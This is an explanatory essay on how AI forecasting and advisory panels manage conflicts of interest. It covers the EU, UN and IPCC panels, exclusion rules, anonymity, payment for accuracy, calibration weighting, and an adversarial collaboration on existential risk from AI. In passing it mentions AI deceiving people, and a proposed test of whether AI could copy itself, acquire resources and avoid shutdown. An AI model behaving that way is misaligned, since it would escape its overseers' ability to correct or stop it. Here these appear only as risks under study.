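A stricter control is to keep people with certain interests off the panel. The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel to advise the regulators of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's (2025) call for applicants ruled out anyone employed by or under contract to a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, either when they applied or at any point during their term. Applicants also had to declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise their independence, including the interests of close family members, and keep the declaration up to date. The declarations are public, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and the Commission's AI Office must manage any conflicts. The Commission announced 60 experts in June 2026.

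This rule is broad enough to cover someone who works for a small company selling AI software to dentists. But an engineer who left OpenAI the month before applying, and still owned shares, would pass the employment test. She would have to declare the shares, and the AI Office could then object.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has looser rules. Its 40 members include people from the private sector, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for independence and scientific rigour, excludes UN employees, allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. But governments couldn't agree on detailed operating principles, and the resolution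 left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a more developed system. Its conflict-of-interest policy, which its member states decide, distinguishes conflicts of interest from strong opinions. A scientist who stands to gain nothing personally from her view has no conflict, however firmly she holds it. The IPCC tries to balance strong views by choosing author teams with a range of them.

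| Panel | Who can't serve | What members declare | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Employees and contractors of AI providers | Any interest that could compromise independence, including close family's; public | The AI Office |
| UN panel | UN employees, or a third person with the same nationality or affiliation | Financial, professional and personal conflicts | Three UN bodies reviewed candidates; the resolution set no procedure for later checks |
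| IPCC | People with a conflict that can't be resolved | Professional, financial and other interests; confidential | A standing committee |

The International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 governments and international bodies support, relies more on separating roles. Independent experts write it and decide its content. Governments nominate an advisory panel, and AI companies can comment on drafts. The companies can therefore contribute some of their knowledge without deciding what the report says, though they can still choose what to mention in their comments.

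People have questioned the UN panel's independence. The organisers chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Inquirer reports that the United States complained about the "nontransparent way" they did it. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Tech Policy Press's *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* points out that three rich governments and a private fund built on technology wealth pay for the panel's work. It contrasts the panel with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database.

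Rules about employers also miss some relevant interests. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report. He has warned publicly about AI, so deciding that the danger was small would hurt his reputation. Under the IPCC's definition, his public position is probably an opinion rather than a conflict of interest. Excluding him for it would be odd, since a rule against people with public views would leave few experts.

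Complete separation from the companies is also hard to achieve. Sarma and colleagues' report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but they used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to do most of the drafting. People directed the work and checked and revised the text.

### When excluding insiders helps

Excluding people removes their bias, but it also leaves a smaller panel with less knowledge. The usual way to compare these effects is the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between a forecast and the truth:

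mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the forecast would be off on average across repeated panels drawn from the same groups. Variance is how much the forecast would change from one panel to the next.

A hypothetical panel of eight company staff and eight outsiders forecasts the year of a milestone. Individual forecasts within each group have a standard deviation of 12 years, so the variance of the average is 12²/16 = 9 for the full panel and 12²/8 = 18 for the outsiders alone. In both cases below, the company staff's dates are on average ten years earlier than the outsiders'.

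| | Outsiders' bias | Company staff's bias | Error of full panel | Error without company staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | None | 10 years too early | 5² + 9 = 34 | 0² + 18 = 18 |
| Case 2 | 6 years too late | 4 years too early | 1² + 9 = 10 | 6² + 18 = 54 |

In case 1 the outsiders are right, and excluding the company staff cuts the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) from 5.8 years to 4.2. In case 2 the outsiders haven't seen the newest models and underestimate how fast progress will be. Excluding the company staff raises the typical error from 3.2 years to 7.3, even though the staff are biased in this case too.

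The organisers would see the same ten-year gap in both cases, so they couldn't tell from the answers whether to exclude anyone. They may still have other good reasons to exclude people. When a panel advises a regulator, people who can't check its work need to be able to trust it, and a member who works at OpenAI could help the company by what she says about a rival. These reasons apply much less to an anonymous survey about dates.

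### Quotas, and a panel with nine insiders

A quota reserves places on a panel for people from each kind of employer, so the organizers set the number of insiders instead of leaving it to who replies. This addresses selection into the panel, but not selection into jobs at AI companies. If the companies choose which staff take part, or have to give permission, the panel may get the most loyal ones. There is no agreed number of places for company staff, for the same reason that nobody knows how much weight to give them in a survey.

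The 2026 study that asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI had no such quota, and only nine participants said they worked at frontier AI companies. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and read each other's reasons between rounds. Experts rated only the risks in subjects they knew. For example, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, such as an AI's ability to deceive people or design weapons. If company staff were as common in this group as in the whole panel, it included about four of them.

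In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave an average 21.5% chance that such capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Five insiders could hardly have affected the average. If all five had said 0% instead of agreeing with everyone else, it would have been about one point lower, and if all five had said 50%, about one point higher.

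The researchers could not have learned much by reporting the insiders' answers separately, either. Judging by the study's margin of error, individual answers had a standard deviation of around 26 points. The average of five such answers has a margin of error of about ±23 points, so the insiders could have seemed to differ greatly from the rest by chance.

Some of the questions were about what happens inside the companies. The experts thought sensible, affordable precautions would reduce the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities to 12%, and that developers of general-purpose models had more responsibility than almost anyone else for taking precautions. How much a precaution helps depends partly on what the companies already do, which their staff know best. One panelist doubted that AI could create its own goals yet, but added that companies might have such systems in private testing.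 A panelist from one of those companies might have known, but might not have been allowed to say.

A panel with few insiders can also be biased. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and that participants rated the risks they specialised in. If company staff were less worried, having few of them on the panel would presumably add to any bias towards worry, but too few took part to show whether they were.

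### Anonymity

Anonymity protects experts from employers, colleagues and the public, so it mainly reduces bias in what they report. An employee can say that her company's forecasts are too optimistic without risking her job. In a Delphi study, anonymity also stops participants from deferring to the most famous one among them.

The Delphi researchers acknowledge in their statement on competing interests that some participants may have had commercial or policy interests in AI. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of individual interests. This is true for any one person, whose answer is only a small part of the average, but it doesn't correct for interests that many participants share. If 100 experts all give answers that are five points too high, the average is also five points too high, even if the answers are anonymous.

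Anonymity also hides the experience behind each comment. A comment from someone who had spent a month testing an unreleased model would have looked the same as one from someone who had read about it in the news. Organisers could attach a label such as "works at a frontier AI company" to each comment, but with only nine such people on a panel, colleagues might guess who wrote it.

### Paying for accuracy

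Payments for taking part encourage people to reply, while payments for accuracy are meant to make their answers honest. Suppose a forecaster starts with c dollars and loses c times her Brier score on a single question. If she believes an event has probability p but states q, she should expect to lose c(q − p)² dollars more than if she had stated p, so she does best by stating p if she has no other incentives.

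Now suppose she has a reason to exaggerate, worth b dollars for going from 0% to 100%. She does best by stating

q = p + b / (2c)

If the stake is worth $40 and the payment for accuracy is $100, a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% will report 50%. Raising the payment to $1,000 brings her answer down to 32%. Larger payments could work well for an ordinary employee who mainly wants to please her colleagues, but they can't work for a founder whose company might gain billions from an early forecast.

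Payment does much less to prevent sincere mistakes, such as those of the paid experts in METR's 2025 trial. It is also a weaker incentive on distant questions, because at 5% interest, a promise of $100 in 20 years is worth about $38 today. A forecaster who thinks AGI will make everyone rich, or kill everyone, has even less reason to care about a payment due after AGI arrives.

### Scoring forecasts that resolve too late

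Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets organisers reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Organisers put skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person for predicting another group's median forecast. They can settle the payments within days, even for a question about 2100. If everyone expects the other group to try to work out the correct answer, the best way to predict that group's median is usually to do the same.

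Reciprocal scoring gives a forecaster a reason to keep her personal stake out of her forecast, because the other group doesn't share it, but also to leave out anything only she knows. Suppose an engineer has seen an unreleased model and puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 70%, but expects a group of outsiders to say 30%. Her best strategy is to answer 30%. Reciprocal scoring also doesn't correct mistakes that both groups share. If everyone assumes that the others will repeat a well-known survey result, they can all get full marks by repeating it too.

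### Weighting by past accuracy

Organisers can test experts instead of judging them by where they work. In the best-known method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall below her low values, 45% between her low and middle values, 45% between her middle and high values, and 5% above her high values.

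Let pᵢ be these four expected shares and sᵢ the shares she actually gets on N questions. The distance between them is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and her calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I)

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. C is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Her information score, H, is higher if her ranges are narrow compared with a spread-out reference distribution. Her weight is

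w = C × H if C is at least some minimum, and 0 otherwise

The panel's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The following invented example uses 20 test questions and a minimum calibration score of 0.05.

| Expert | Truths in each of the four ranges | C | H | C × H | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 47% |
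| Ben | 3, 9, 7, 1 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 0.57 | 53% |
| Carla | 6, 8, 5, 1 | 0.003 | 2.0 | 0.006 | 0% |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but Ben gets slightly more weight because he is reasonably well calibrated and much more precise. Carla is the most precise of the three, but the true answer was below her low value six times when it should have been about once. If the questions were about dates, this would mean that events often happened sooner than she thought likely.

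The main advantage of this method is that owning shares in OpenAI reduces a forecaster's weight only if it makes their forecasts worse. The method could be the best way to combine forecasts of next year's test scores and revenues, because organisers can write plenty of questions about them.

The method is much harder to use for AGI because the calibration score treats the questions as independent, which most AI questions aren't, and recent questions would favour anyone who leans towards early dates. Carla might simply have been unlucky in the period the organisers chose.

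### Regression and separate reporting

Organisers can also collect everyone's answers and try to separate the causes afterwards. A regression for timelines might look like this:

stated date = a + b × stake + c × access + d × earlier belief + error

The coefficient b estimates how many years a stake adds to or subtracts from a forecast among people with the same access and earlier belief. Researchers would need to measure all three, but few surveys ask about shareholdings or what respondents believed before they took their jobs. If researchers leave out earlier belief, the estimated effect of stake or access will include some of the effect of earlier belief.

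Even with a complete set of measurements, a survey may not be able to separate the effects of stake and access, because the two are correlated. If their correlation is r, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At r = 0.9 this factor is about 5.3, so the survey would need more than five times as many people to be equally precise.

Reporting each group separately is simpler, requires fewer assumptions, and shows agreements and differences that a combined figure would hide. In May 2024, for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults the same questions about whether AI would ever have experiences of its own. In both groups, the median estimate of the year by which this would be 50% likely was 2050. But the median researcher saw a 10% chance that it would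 never happen, compared with 25% for the public.

Reporting each group's forecasts separately shows where the groups disagree but doesn't correct anyone's bias, so readers still have to decide whom to believe. It also requires groups large enough to report on, which is again a problem with only nine insiders.

### Eight weeks of argument

Getting experts to talk to each other could reduce their disagreement if some of them haven't heard the best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, because the two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed.

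The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated online and made forecasts. They also held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, in which a sceptic and a concerned participant had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

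| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, and would probably have lowered them without the project.

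Participants suggested about 250 ideas for near-term questions that might settle the argument. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The two sides largely agreed that AI would probably become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the concerned group expected by 2045 and the sceptics by 2450. But they gave similar chances that AI would do severe damage to humanity within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned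 group and 30% for the sceptics.

Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, which is good evidence that the disagreement didn't come from failing to understand them. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of it to differences in their broader outlooks. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. One of the things most likely to change participants' minds was learning that their own peers had changed theirs.

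But the institute had chosen people because they strongly disagreed, so ordinary experts might be easier to persuade. Open Philanthropy, which has funded a lot of work on AI risk, paid for the project and recommended some of the concerned participants. The project tested only the effect of information that people could share through reading and discussion, so it can't show what the sceptics would have thought after six months inside a frontier AI company.

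### Separating stake from access

Researchers could test how a financial stake or access to unreleased models affects forecasts by putting the same questions to people who are otherwise alike. Large companies make this easier because many of their employees own shares but never see an unreleased model. The dates in this table are invented.

| | Works with unreleased models | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
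| Owns shares in an AI developer | Google DeepMind engineers: 2034 | Engineers on Google Maps: 2043 |
| Owns no such shares | Outside testers, such as METR's: 2037 | University researchers: 2046 |

With these results, a stake would make the forecast date three years earlier and access would make it nine years earlier, each regardless of the other. Together, the two effects account for the whole 12-year gap between the DeepMind engineers and the university researchers. If the stake made a much larger difference among people with access than among people without it, the two effects couldn't simply be added.

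Researchers would have to match people on training, experience and, above all, what they expected of AI before they took their current jobs. Old blog posts and survey answers would be better evidence of those expectations than people's memories. Researchers would also have to ask everyone the same version of each question.

The groups would never perfectly separate interests from experience. Outside testers depend on AI companies for access, which gives them a stake too, and an engineer on Google Maps may hear about new models from colleagues. Researchers could partly solve the first problem by lending an unreleased model to a random half of the university group. They can't assign shares at random, but they could question the same employees before and after a planned share sale.

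Such a study would also have to be fairly large. If the difference within matched pairs has a standard deviation of 15 years, about 22 pairs would give a good chance of detecting the nine-year effect of access. Detecting the three-year effect of a stake would take nearly 200 pairs. LEAP has only 20 people from the leading AI companies.
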